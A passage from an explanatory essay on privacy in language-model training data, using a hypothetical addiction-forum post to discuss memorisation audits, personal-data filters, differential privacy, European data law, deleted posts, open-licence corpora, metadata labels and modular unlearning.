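So people in Owen's position often do think about the risk and accept it because they want help. But they mostly worry about being recognised by someone, such as a partner or stalker, which tells us little about how they would regard a company that copies the whole forum. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, a study that used Reddit posts, acknowledges that their writers never consented and may not expect their posts to inform mental-health algorithms.

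People seem fairly comfortable with some uses of their posts if nobody can identify them. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, a review, describes a 2016 study of 26 Twitter users, some of whom had been diagnosed with depression. The participants broadly supported using public posts to monitor the population's health if researchers concealed who wrote them. Most participants were young men, and monitoring depression for public health is easier to support than building a commercial product.

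Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested the five parameters more directly, though with chat logs instead of forum posts. They showed each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios in which somebody received the user's conversations. The details varied at random, including the recipient (such as a hospital or a big technology company) and the purpose (such as training future AI models, personalising advertisements or fighting terrorism). Asking for consent, making the conversations anonymous and removing identifying details each made the sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect.

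This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as important. It also differs from Gero and colleagues' interviews, in which novelists and poets cared a good deal about who wanted their work and why. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. Another possibility is that a writer thinks about where a finished poem might go, while someone who has confided a secret mostly wants it to stay where they shared it. In that case, Owen would care less about a developer's good intentions than about whether anyone could trace the post to him.

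Concern about privacy seems to be growing. Naveen Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Discourse and Emotional Dynamics in Mental Health Information Interaction on Reddit*, found about 50 per cent more talk of privacy in 2025 than in 2020 across 14 Reddit communities. But some of these communities exist to discuss privacy law, and the paper is inconsistent about the period its data covers. The talk was also mainly about medical records and data breaches, so the study is little evidence of how people view AI training.

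### What audits have found

Developers of the leading models don't publish their corpora, so outsiders have audited public ones. Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that other researchers assembled from Common Crawl for training image models. They searched a random 0.1% of it for text that suggested a résumé and, after discarding templates and illegible scans, had 805 résumés. For 168 of these, they found a real person online whose details matched in at least three respects. That implies about 168,000 such résumés in the whole collection, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000, so they estimate at least 136,000.

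Some of these résumés disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. Others gave a referee's contact details or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Résumés illustrate Nissenbaum's point well, because applicants want strangers to read them only if those strangers are employers.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by using software to find and blur faces. Hong and colleagues ran a different face detector on 100,000 images and checked by eye those where the original software had found no face. The original software had missed a real face in 854 of the 100,000 images. That is less than 1 per cent, but at that rate it missed faces in at least 100 million images across the whole collection. Most of the missed faces were too small to recognise easily, though many were clear.

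These findings show that with billions of items, even precautions with a low error rate leave many people exposed. They are about pictures, though, so they don't establish how many confessions a text corpus contains.

A model won't necessarily repeat the personal information in its training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Pythia, a family of research models whose training text is public. They hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from that text. They gave each model the words that came before a detail in the original document and checked whether it continued with the exact detail. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the details, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced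 2.7 per cent. The largest reproduced nearly 20 per cent of the email addresses but under 5 per cent of the phone numbers.

The test probably overstates the danger from a curious stranger, who wouldn't usually have the original surrounding text. Some of the addresses may also have been easier to memorise because they appeared many times in the corpus. But memorisation increased with model size, and today's leading models are far larger than Pythia. The test also covered only details with a standard format, so it couldn't show how often a model would connect a harbour town, a bakery and a disease, the connection that could hurt Owen's sister.

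### Filters and Owen's post

The most common protection is a filter that searches for such formats. For Apertus, the Swiss model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a placeholder. This would remove Owen's email address but leave in the painkillers, the diagnosis, the bakery and the name of the town.

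Patterns also match text that isn't personal. Using improved patterns, Subramani and colleagues found about 1.28 million apparent US phone numbers in Pythia's training text, but they estimate that only about 278,000 were real. The Swiss team left its mathematics and computer code unmasked because false matches are common there.

A stricter filter could remove names and places too, but a story can identify someone without either. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 240 invented profiles based on answers to an American health survey. The model played each person in a conversation with a chatbot about their troubles, with instructions to keep personal information private by default. Another model then read each conversation and tried to fill in 21 facts about the person, such as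 age, occupation and use of medication. It could recover between 33 and 41 per cent of each profile, and its first guesses were right about three quarters of the time. A conversation about someone's mental health will naturally reveal something about it, and knowing a person's age and job isn't the same as knowing who they are. However, Krsek and colleagues cite research that a combination of three demographic attributes can be enough to single out 83 per cent of Americans.

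Detectors that read for meaning would work better than those that match patterns. Subramani and colleagues say that model-based detectors are too slow for a whole corpus. But if a small language model could read text for five cents per million tokens, checking the 13 trillion tokens that GPT-4 reportedly trained on would cost $650,000, a small sum next to the cost of training GPT-4. The small model could flag Owen's post as a health disclosure and change "the only bakery" in a named town to "a small business". It would make mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention evidence that removing some personal details may lead a model to memorise others that remain. Even so, developers that rely on pattern matching alone can no longer say that nothing better is possible.

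Apertus has another protection that works during training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the Goldfish loss, which skips the scoring step for a small share of tokens, about 0.3 trillion out of 15 trillion. The model is not trained to predict the skipped tokens, so if it starts to recite a passage, it tends to go wrong at one of them. The team planted passages from old books in the corpus up to 128 times each and found that the method largely prevented the model from reciting them.

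That helps Owen much less than it helps a novelist who objects that the model can reproduce her chapters, because a model could still learn that a baker in that town has Huntington's without memorising his wording.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record in a dataset can change the result of a computation by much. A training method A satisfies it if, for any two corpora that differ in one record and for any set of possible finished models,

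Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

- D is the corpus with Owen's post, and D′ is the same corpus without it.
- S is any set of finished models, such as all those that would name the baker's disease when someone asks about the town.
- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At zero, the post can make no difference at all, and larger values allow a bigger difference.

To achieve this, the training program limits how far any one record can shift the model's parameters, then adds random noise to mask the remaining effect. Suppose training without Owen's post would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a model that names the disease. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so training with the post would have at most about a 7.4 in 100,000 chance.

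For years, differential privacy seemed impractical for large models because the noise it adds damages what they learn. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with this method. Its ε is at most 2, with a very small additional term that allows for rare exceptions. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but Google also said the model was roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. A developer that wanted this protection for a leading model would probably have to give up a good deal of capability.

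The guarantee also covers less than it seems to, because it applies to a single record, which in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Owen's post would fit in one, but people in support forums rarely post only once. *Leveraging stylometry analysis to identify unique characteristics of peer support user groups* studies two Australian forums for people with mental illness and their carers, where 2,357 members wrote 70,179 posts, or about 30 each. For k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. If Owen's posts fill 30 sequences and all mention his sister, ε rises from 2 to 60. The limit is then e^60, or about a hundred trillion trillion, which is too high to rule anything out.

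In practice, 30 posts would change the model far less than the formula allows. But the main attraction of differential privacy is that it offers a proof instead of a reasonable hope, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* A developer could treat all of one person's writing as a single record, but would then need to know which posts belong together, and cleaning often discards the usernames. Even grouping all of Owen's posts wouldn't fully protect his sister, because other members would have replied to him about her, and her neighbours might be discussing her illness elsewhere.

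### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues conclude that neither filters nor differential privacy can preserve privacy in the ordinary sense. In their main example, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and then tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's. A filter for the word "divorce" misses the question about custody, which reveals just as much. Deleting the entire conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

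Brown and colleagues argue that consent doesn't solve the problem, because one person can't consent on another's behalf and even experts don't fully understand the risks. People remember secrets and judge whom to tell, and they thought language models were nowhere near being able to do the same. They therefore recommend training only on text that people explicitly intended for the public, and fine-tuning on a person's private text only if that person alone will use the resulting model.

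Since 2022, VaultGemma has shown that a developer can train a model from scratch with differential privacy, though it hasn't solved the problem of secrets that span many records. Models are now much better at understanding context, so a model might well recognise that Bob's question about custody is sensitive. Developers train chatbots to refuse to reveal private details about ordinary people. This is closer to how humans keep secrets, but people sometimes get round refusals, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. Training without doubtful text has also become more practical. In 2025 a group that included Kandpal and Raffel trained models with 7 billion parameters on public-domain and openly licensed text, and the models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size.

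The recommendation has a weakness that better technology can't fix. It depends on what the writer intended, but a writer can intend to publish someone else's secret. If Owen wrote a memoir, he would want everyone to read it, and it would reveal more about his sister's illness than his post did. Newspapers likewise publish private details about crime victims. The rule would also exclude much text that reveals nothing about anyone, such as a public thread about repairing a boiler, because its members never thought about how wide an audience they wanted.

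The rule is more convincing for places where people confide in each other. Brown and colleagues cite support groups as a setting where many people may share a secret that is still private. Owen's forum is public so that people who need it can find it, but that doesn't mean its members were writing for the whole world.

### If nothing ever leaks

A real case suggests that Owen could still have a complaint even if a developer could guarantee that no one would ever learn anything about him or his sister from its model. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had removed identifying details from conversations and shared them with a for-profit company it had set up to improve customer service software. Many people were appalled, and the charity ended the arrangement within days. The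 objection was that the charity had used what people confided in a counsellor to help a company sell something, not that a texter's secret had got out.

Owen has a weaker complaint than those texters, because nobody promised him confidentiality. A trainee counsellor could read his forum for months to learn how people talk about addiction, and few of its members would think she had wronged them. A secret also doesn't seem to be lost when no person learns it. People let spam filters scan their email every day and don't feel anybody has read it.

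But the developer also keeps a readable copy of the post, which employees can look at and hackers can steal. If the developer publishes its corpus, anyone can search it for the name of the town. These dangers exist even if the finished model never reveals anything from the post. So learning from the post seems to do Owen little or no wrong in itself, but he has a good complaint if the developer stores it carelessly or keeps it longer than it needs to. Developers also can't guarantee that a model won't leak what it was trained on, so every actual training run imposes some risk on people who didn't agree to it.

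The American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog take a harder line in *The Great Scrape*. They accept that scraping makes search engines, archives and useful research possible, but argue that scraping for AI conflicts with almost every principle of privacy law. Scrapers collect personal information without notice, consent or a specific purpose, keep it whether or not they need it, and use it for things people didn't have in mind when they shared it. People usually can't ask a scraper to delete their data because they don't know who has it.

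Solove and Hartzog's best examples are systems such as Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media so that its customers could identify strangers by their faces. Clearview sold information about particular people, whereas a language model's developer has no interest in Owen as an individual and would find his post just as useful if every identifying detail were changed. Their principles still apply to the developer's copy of the post, but the harm that makes Clearview so objectionable is only a side effect of training a language model, and the developer can reduce it.

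There is also a case for using the post. Someone who is hiding pills from his wife may be unable to afford a therapist or too ashamed to see one, but he can ask a chatbot at three in the morning. *A bridge, not a destination* reports that about a billion people have mental health disorders, and mentions early evidence that AI-assisted support can reduce depression and distress, along with worries about harmful advice. If posts like Owen's help a model respond better to such a person, using them serves the forum's purpose, which is for people in trouble to learn from others who have been through it. That counts in favour of the new use under Nissenbaum's test.

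Chatbots can help people, but how much that counts in favour of training on support forums depends on whether the forum posts are what makes them helpful. Nobody seems to have published evidence on this. Models also learn from textbooks on addiction and published memoirs, and a developer can pay counsellors to write examples. A developer could test the forums' contribution by training two small models, one of them without any support forums, as Fan and colleagues did with websites that had opted out, and then asking clinicians to compare the answers.

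Even if the forums turned out to matter a great deal, the benefit would rarely require the details that put Owen at risk. A model can learn that bad news in the family can make an addiction worse, and how a man sounds when he's ashamed of it, without learning which town he lives in. The benefit to others and the writer's privacy conflict only in unusual cases, where a detail that would help another reader also identifies the writer. For example, someone else with an addiction and a family history of Huntington's might want an answer that depends on that combination.

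The benefit argument also depends on people continuing to post. Lobban and colleagues (2025), who study online peer support for mental health, warn that members who feel that others are using their data in ways they haven't agreed to may feel unsafe and leave. A forum that loses its members can't help the next person, and it produces fewer posts to learn from. A developer's openness about how it uses such text therefore partly protects the forums it relies on. A general-purpose model will also write advertisements for painkillers, which has nothing to do with the forum's purpose. The developer can't reasonably justify taking a post by its most sympathetic use while refusing to disclose the others.

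### The sister's claim, and European law

Owen can't consent for his sister, just as Ruth couldn't for her brother, so the developer's duty to protect her can't depend on his permission. The developer has to remove whatever would identify her before training. Asking for her consent would require finding out who she is, which would itself invade her privacy.

European data protection law comes closer to recognising her claim than copyright does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public, and gives rights to the person described, whoever wrote the text. The rules are stricter for health information, which a company may process only if one of a short list of conditions applies. One is explicit consent, and another is that the person has "manifestly" made the information public. Hong and colleagues, who analysed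 the regulation as it stood in 2025, read the second condition as covering only what people deliberately disclose about themselves. It might therefore apply to Owen's addiction, but it can't apply to his sister's diagnosis.

For less sensitive personal information, developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people affected. Hong and colleagues doubt that scraping on this scale would pass this test, since people had no reason to expect it. European authorities have been more accommodating. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, accepted that a developer could rely on legitimate interests, depending on the case. It added that a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to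 stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would confirm legitimate interests as a basis for developing AI and allow some sensitive data to remain in a corpus after the developer has tried to remove it.

Under this approach, a developer may use a corpus that contains some secrets if it has done enough about them. That seems right for the web as a whole, because nobody could check every page by hand. It is too lenient for a site dedicated to discussing illness or addiction, because the developer can tell from the site's name that it is about to collect sensitive information.

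The sister's legal rights are also hard to use. She could object, or ask a developer to erase what it holds about her, but only if she knew about the post. The developer would then have to find a text that doesn't contain her name. California law protects her less because it excludes much information that is lawfully public. That exclusion, however, is meant mainly for what people disclose themselves and what appears in widely distributed media.

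### Deleted posts

A year later Owen has stopped taking the pills and deletes his post, but any copies from old crawls remain. Brown and colleagues observe that a model trained on an earlier version of a page can unintentionally preserve what people have since removed.

Deleted and removed posts are common. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of chatbot discussions in 20 Reddit communities, found that about 181,000 of 849,603 posts, more than a fifth, had been deleted or removed, and excluded them all. That figure includes posts that moderators took down, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds about posting. *Towards Expectation Detection in Language* (2026), a study of health discussions on Reddit, also excluded posts that users had deleted. It doesn't publish the text of the posts, only scripts for fetching them from Reddit, so anyone who repeats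 the study later will get only the posts that are still there.

Sharing links instead of text doesn't always work well. CommonPool also consists of links, with a caption for each image. When Hong and colleagues tried to download their sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the images were unavailable, many because the site had moved them or was refusing access. Their captions were still in the collection, including any names in them. Hong and colleagues also traced a military document showing someone's social security number to a social media account in that person's name. Another site had a copy, so deleting the original would not have helped. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a similar collection, and asked to have them removed, one of its makers replied that the site hosting the images was responsible.

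A developer could do better by checking, before each new training run, whether pages from support forums are still online, and dropping those that are gone. The Swiss team did something similar when it applied current robots.txt files to old pages, but this takes more work because the developer has to check each page, not just each site. Some pages will be missing only because the forum has closed, so the developer would lose some text that its writers never meant to withdraw. But it can't ask them, and with confessions, dropping too much is safer than keeping too much. Where a developer licenses posts from the host, the contract can require it to act on deletions. *PETLP* (2025) quotes Reddit's policy, which gives the chance to impose "meaningful protections" as a reason for licensing. These measures don't change a model that has already finished training.

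### Children

Some members of support forums are children who may not tell anyone their age, and a developer can't reliably work it out from their writing. Children are more likely than adults to post something they will later badly want to take back. The GDPR recognises this by giving people a specific right to have information erased if an online service collected it when they were children.

*#BeSeen*, a British study of young people's views on sharing images of self-harm online, found that most were positive about letting researchers use their social media posts, but stressed that they wanted to give consent. "They need to ask first. If they ask, I wouldn't mind," said a girl aged 16 to 19. They were talking about mental health research, though, and companies have given them less reason for trust than researchers have.

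Adults also disclose things about children too young to object. Hong and colleagues found a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, where a parent may well have agreed to publication, perhaps to raise money for treatment. That agreement didn't cover training, and the child may grow up to prefer that nobody knew about the condition.

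A developer that can't identify children's posts one by one can recognise a forum for teenagers who self-harm, and leave out the whole forum unless its host has asked members' permission. The model might then be worse at talking to teenagers who self-harm. The developer could partly compensate by paying clinicians to write examples, or by inviting adults who once belonged to such forums to contribute what they remember.

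## Training methods that depend on the source of a text

A developer can leave a forum for teenagers who self-harm out of its training data only if it knows which texts came from that forum. With a good record of where each text came from, it can choose what to include before training, change how the model learns from particular texts during training, or try to remove what the model learned from them afterwards.

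### How provenance gets lost

Much of this record usually disappears before training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers routinely discard a document's source, author and date during preprocessing and train on the text alone. The web address tends to survive longest, because many corpora derive from Common Crawl, which stores an address with every page.

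The terms on which somebody shared a text are harder to recover. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Anyone who copies the work from there gets the wrong licence too. Licences on whole collections also mislead people. FineWeb, a large web corpus, has an open licence, but it covers only the compilation, and the copyright in each page stays with its owner.

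Mistakes also build up as people rework each other's data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports an audit of a Tamil language model. One of the model's datasets, a Tamil version of a set of examples from Stanford, came with a licence that permits commercial use, although Stanford had released the original for non-commercial use only. The developers had also used two text-recognition programs whose terms restrict training on their output. They asked both providers for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October 2026.

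A team that sets out to keep good records can do much better. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, with a table listing the provider, date, place, language and legal basis for each of 294,369 documents. Even so, libraries had declared only 93 per cent of the documents from the Internet Archive to be in the public domain.

### Training only on open text

The simplest way to take a text's source into account is to train only on text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. The largest attempt is the Common Pile, which contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books, court decisions, wikis and transcripts of more than 1.1 million YouTube videos. It took two years, according to EleutherAI's announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*. Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated the cost of writing a corpus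 from scratch, worked on it.

The team took unusual care over licences. It chose the YouTube channels by hand. It also checked the 1,000 largest websites whose pages carried a Creative Commons notice, because such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page. It left out several collections whose licence records it didn't trust.

The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. *Comma v0.1-2T*, the larger run's web page, compares it with models of the same size that trained on about as many tokens of unlicensed text. The scores are percentages:

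| Model | School and professional subjects | Everyday situations | Writing code | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T (open text only) | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| OLMo Twin | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

So a developer could have matched Meta's 2023 model without breaking the terms anyone had set for the use of their writing. It's less clear that a developer could build a leading model this way. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

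To explain the weak result on everyday situations, Kandpal and colleagues cite research finding that performance on this test depends most on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in their corpus. Ruth's post is that kind of writing. People who write such pages rarely attach a licence, so a rule that admits only licensed text excludes most of them, including those who would have agreed.

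The corpus still contains casual writing by people who probably never thought about training. It includes questions and answers from Stack Exchange, whose users post under an open licence, and the logs of Ubuntu's public chat rooms since 2004. Kandpal and colleagues accept that an open licence doesn't show that the rights holder had language models in mind, though many such licences grant rights in formats "now known or hereafter devised". An open licence also doesn't show that a person described in the text, such as Owen's sister, consented to its use.

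Openly licensed text is much scarcer outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents what was then the largest such collection in German, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is less than a sixth of the tokens in Comma's shorter training run. Some developers avoid using living writers' work almost entirely by training only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, including one with 13 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1930 and so contains little about antibiotics.

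Some developers apply the rule only to the last stage of training. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a model that reads medical research. The version fine-tuned on every article stayed private because 1,226 of the articles had restrictive licences or none. The public version was fine-tuned only on permissively licensed articles. But that version started from an existing model, Qwen3-4B, and before fine-tuning it was trained on medical abstracts whose licences nobody had checked individually. A writer therefore can't tell from the licences of the final articles whether her work was used in the earlier stages.

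### Giving a text less weight

A developer can also include a text but reduce its effect. To do this, it multiplies the usual prediction score for each token, −ln p, by a weight w:

weighted score = w × (−ln p)

In the earlier example, "drinking" had a probability of 2 per cent and scored 3.9. With a weight of a quarter, the score falls to about 1, and the pull on the parameters shrinks in proportion. A weight of zero, which researchers call masking, gives the model no training in producing that word.

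Showing a source less often has a similar effect. Kandpal and colleagues did this with the Common Pile, where patents were the second-largest source but read little like ordinary prose. They trained a small test model on each large source, then gave a larger share of the final mixture to sources whose models did well. They also repeated small sources that they assumed were good, up to six times in the 1-trillion-token run. They based these weights on how useful the text was, without asking its writers what they wanted. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a passage, so favouring a small source can put its writers' privacy at greater risk.

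Giving a text less weight in training doesn't honour its writer's refusal. If Ruth had said no, training on her post at a quarter of the normal weight would still be using it. Reducing the weight makes more sense as a precaution for text the developer has some right to use but doesn't want the model to recite.

Masking particular words gives limited protection. If someone on Owen's forum writes that the baker in a named town has Huntington's disease, and the developer masks the town, the model is not trained to produce the town's name. But it still reads the name and learns that "Huntington's" follows, so a user who supplies the town could get the diagnosis. Masking the diagnosis instead would prevent this, but the model might still learn to reveal it from a later sentence about symptoms. Replacing the identifying details before training is safer, because the model never reads them.

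### Labelling each document with its source

Metadata conditioning means training a model with a label, such as a web address, attached to each document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, do it like this:

1. They take the site's name from the document's web address, for example en.wikipedia.org.
2. They put the name in front of the document.
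3. They train the model as usual, but score it only on the document and never on the label.
4. They leave out the labels for the last 10 per cent of training.

A label helps because the same words are followed by different text on different sites. Gao and colleagues mention pages about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, which range from biographies to jokes that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Suppose that half the pages beginning with his name come from an encyclopedia, where the next word is "is" nine times in ten and "doesn't" otherwise. The other half come from a joke site, where the proportions are reversed. Without labels, the model can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69. With labels, it can predict each kind of page separately and reduce the loss to 0.33.

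The final phase matters because people don't type a web address before every question. In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 55.7 per cent over ten tests after ordinary training. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3 per cent when the researchers tested it without them. Adding the final phase raised that to 56.7 per cent, which an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens of text to reach instead of 160 billion. Scores still fell on three of the ten tests, by about 1 to 1.6 points.

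Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, who also worked on the study of how honouring opt-outs affects models, couldn't reproduce the benefit of this recipe with a different corpus and different testing software. They did see a benefit from mixing labelled and unlabelled text, nine to one, throughout training. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. The advantage in score was about one point (47.8 against 46.7). It nearly vanished (46.9 against 46.7) when the researchers asked questions without first showing the model five worked examples.

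Labels for topic or rough quality didn't speed up training in that study. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that finely graded quality scores worked about as well as web addresses, while three-level scores didn't help. Giving the model both an address and a finely graded score helped early in training, but by the end the model did no better than one trained without labels.

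At least one developer has used the idea in a large released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a label before each document that gives its type, language, subject area and source. At first the model was also trained to predict the label. The developer later stopped scoring those predictions, expecting that the model had by then learned to use the label.

Labels can also help a model keep local facts apart. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They told every model which country they meant and counted how often it then favoured the right answer for each of two countries. Training with labels raised the rate from 6.04 to 7.78 per cent for models with 1 billion parameters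 and from 21.36 to 24.13 per cent for models with 3 billion. Size evidently mattered far more than labels. The address alone supplied most of the benefit, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that developers should stop removing it from training text.

### When labels hurt

If every training document is labelled with its source, a model gains less from learning to infer the source from the opening words. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages, where the rules behind each sentence were known exactly. Each language's grammar had five levels, with two possible rule sets at each, giving 32 possible grammars. Only half the training sentences had a label identifying the rules that produced them.

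The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and asked it to complete the sentence grammatically. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, they were about equal, at 82 and 83 per cent. A model whose labels described three of the five levels did better than both, at 88 per cent.

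This is a toy language, and real text gives more clues than strings of symbols. But the result fits what Fan and colleagues found with real questions, where labels helped only when the prompt was longer. People often type short questions into chatbots. Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, which might repair the damage, but Gao and colleagues didn't study that stage.

### What a label does not teach

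Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org became something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was the same, 56.7. Topic labels that another model wrote for each document did almost as well. The model evidently benefits from a signal that certain documents belong together, and that signal doesn't have to be the site's real name.

A label doesn't teach a model anything about permission. If a developer marked every post on Ruth's forum "do not repeat", ordinary pretraining would only teach the model what posts with that mark are like. The mark might even make those posts easier to call up. Gao and colleagues could steer their model by putting a web address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 per cent with a trivia site's address and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board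 known for offensive posts. Someone who typed the address of a carers' forum might likewise get text that resembled its members' posts, and possibly a memorised one. That risk would be a good reason to test for leaks both with and without the labels.

A developer could add a stage of training that rewarded the model for treating marked text differently, but a model may know about a source without acting on that knowledge. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents with web addresses attached and told them to disregard unreliable ones. When the only relevant document was a piece of fan fiction or an unsigned rant, every model answered from it more than 35 per cent of the time, and most did so nearly always. Yet the same models could say which sources were more trustworthy when asked directly. These were 2025 models, and those that reasoned at length before answering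 did better.

Labels can speed up training, which gives a developer some self-interested reason to keep addresses, but a random code in place of each address also works. A developer that kept only the codes would train faster but could no longer tell anyone whose text it had used.

### Training a model to name its sources

Estimating which texts influenced an answer is expensive and unreliable, as earlier experiments with tracing showed. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried teaching the model to name the source itself. They took an existing model and proceeded as follows:

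1. They gave each document an identifier and inserted it into the text, for example after every sentence.
2. They continued pretraining on these documents, so that the model learned the identifiers together with the facts.
3. They fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier.
4. They asked about the other documents, to see whether the model could cite sources it had never practised citing.

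The documents were 100,000 artificial collections of facts about invented people, with identifiers made from the first letters of their surnames. The model learned to cite reasonably well, and its general ability to predict text barely declined. But it needed to see each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. When the identifier appeared only at the end of a document, the model failed to cite documents outside the practice set.

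Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, but a fact on the web may appear in thousands, and the experiment doesn't show how to choose among them. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses a more realistic test built from Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, with each document's title as its identifier. The test also includes invented documents whose creators ask developers not to pretrain on them. The paper repeats this request, one of the few times that a condition on a text's use has been passed on to its next user.

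Because the model writes the citation from memory, it can also cite the wrong document. A correct citation shows that the document supports the answer, but the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. The method also weakens privacy, because it strengthens the link between a text and its identifier and relies on the kind of repetition that leads to memorisation. A novelist or a scientist might accept that loss of privacy, but a developer should not use the method on forums like Ruth's.

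### Modules that a developer can switch off

All these methods mix what a model learns from different texts into the same parameters. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, keep some of it apart. Their design is a mixture of experts, a common type of model in which each layer contains several modules and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For an input x, the layer's output is:

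y = Σ pᵢ × Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, pᵢ is the share that the router gives it, and the sum runs over the modules that the router picked. Normally a developer trains all the modules together on everything. Shi and colleagues do it in stages:

1. They train an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner gets a copy and adds a module that starts out identical to the public one.
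3. The owner freezes everything else and trains only that module, and its line in the router, on its own text (50 billion tokens in the experiments).
4. The owner hands over the module and never the text.
5. The developer joins the modules into a single model.

To withdraw, the owner asks the developer to delete the owner's module and its line in the router. No other module trained on the owner's text, so nothing else needs repairing. When the researchers removed a module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed much the same at other tasks.

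The model performs surprisingly well for one assembled from parts. A smaller version with four modules averaged 47.8 per cent over 24 tasks, against 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. The full version has eight modules and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. The modular design takes more computing to run, and a three-module version needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model of the same family.

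Even if the owner never shares the text, the model can reveal some of it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and tried ten times to get the rest. They recovered 0.7 per cent of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1 per cent from a public model that had not been trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive text train the module with differential privacy.

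The arrangement suits large owners with enough text to train a module, such as a newspaper group or a hospital. The experiments simulated the owners, and one of the data sets consisted of Reddit posts. If Reddit trained such a module, the company would decide when to remove it, and a single user who wanted to leave would need the company to retrain the module without her posts. A module trains on a twentieth as many tokens as the public model did, so retraining it would take far less computation than retraining everything, but still too much to do for one person at a time.

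Deleting a module also does not remove whatever the public model learned from republished copies. Deletion works only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who had already downloaded it would keep the module.

### Retraining from scratch

If a text was part of ordinary pretraining, the only sure way to remove its effect is to train the model again without it. Researchers use this as the standard for judging every other method. Suppose that A is the training method, D the corpus, F the text to forget and U a procedure that edits the finished model. Then U counts as exact if, for every set S of possible models,

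Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

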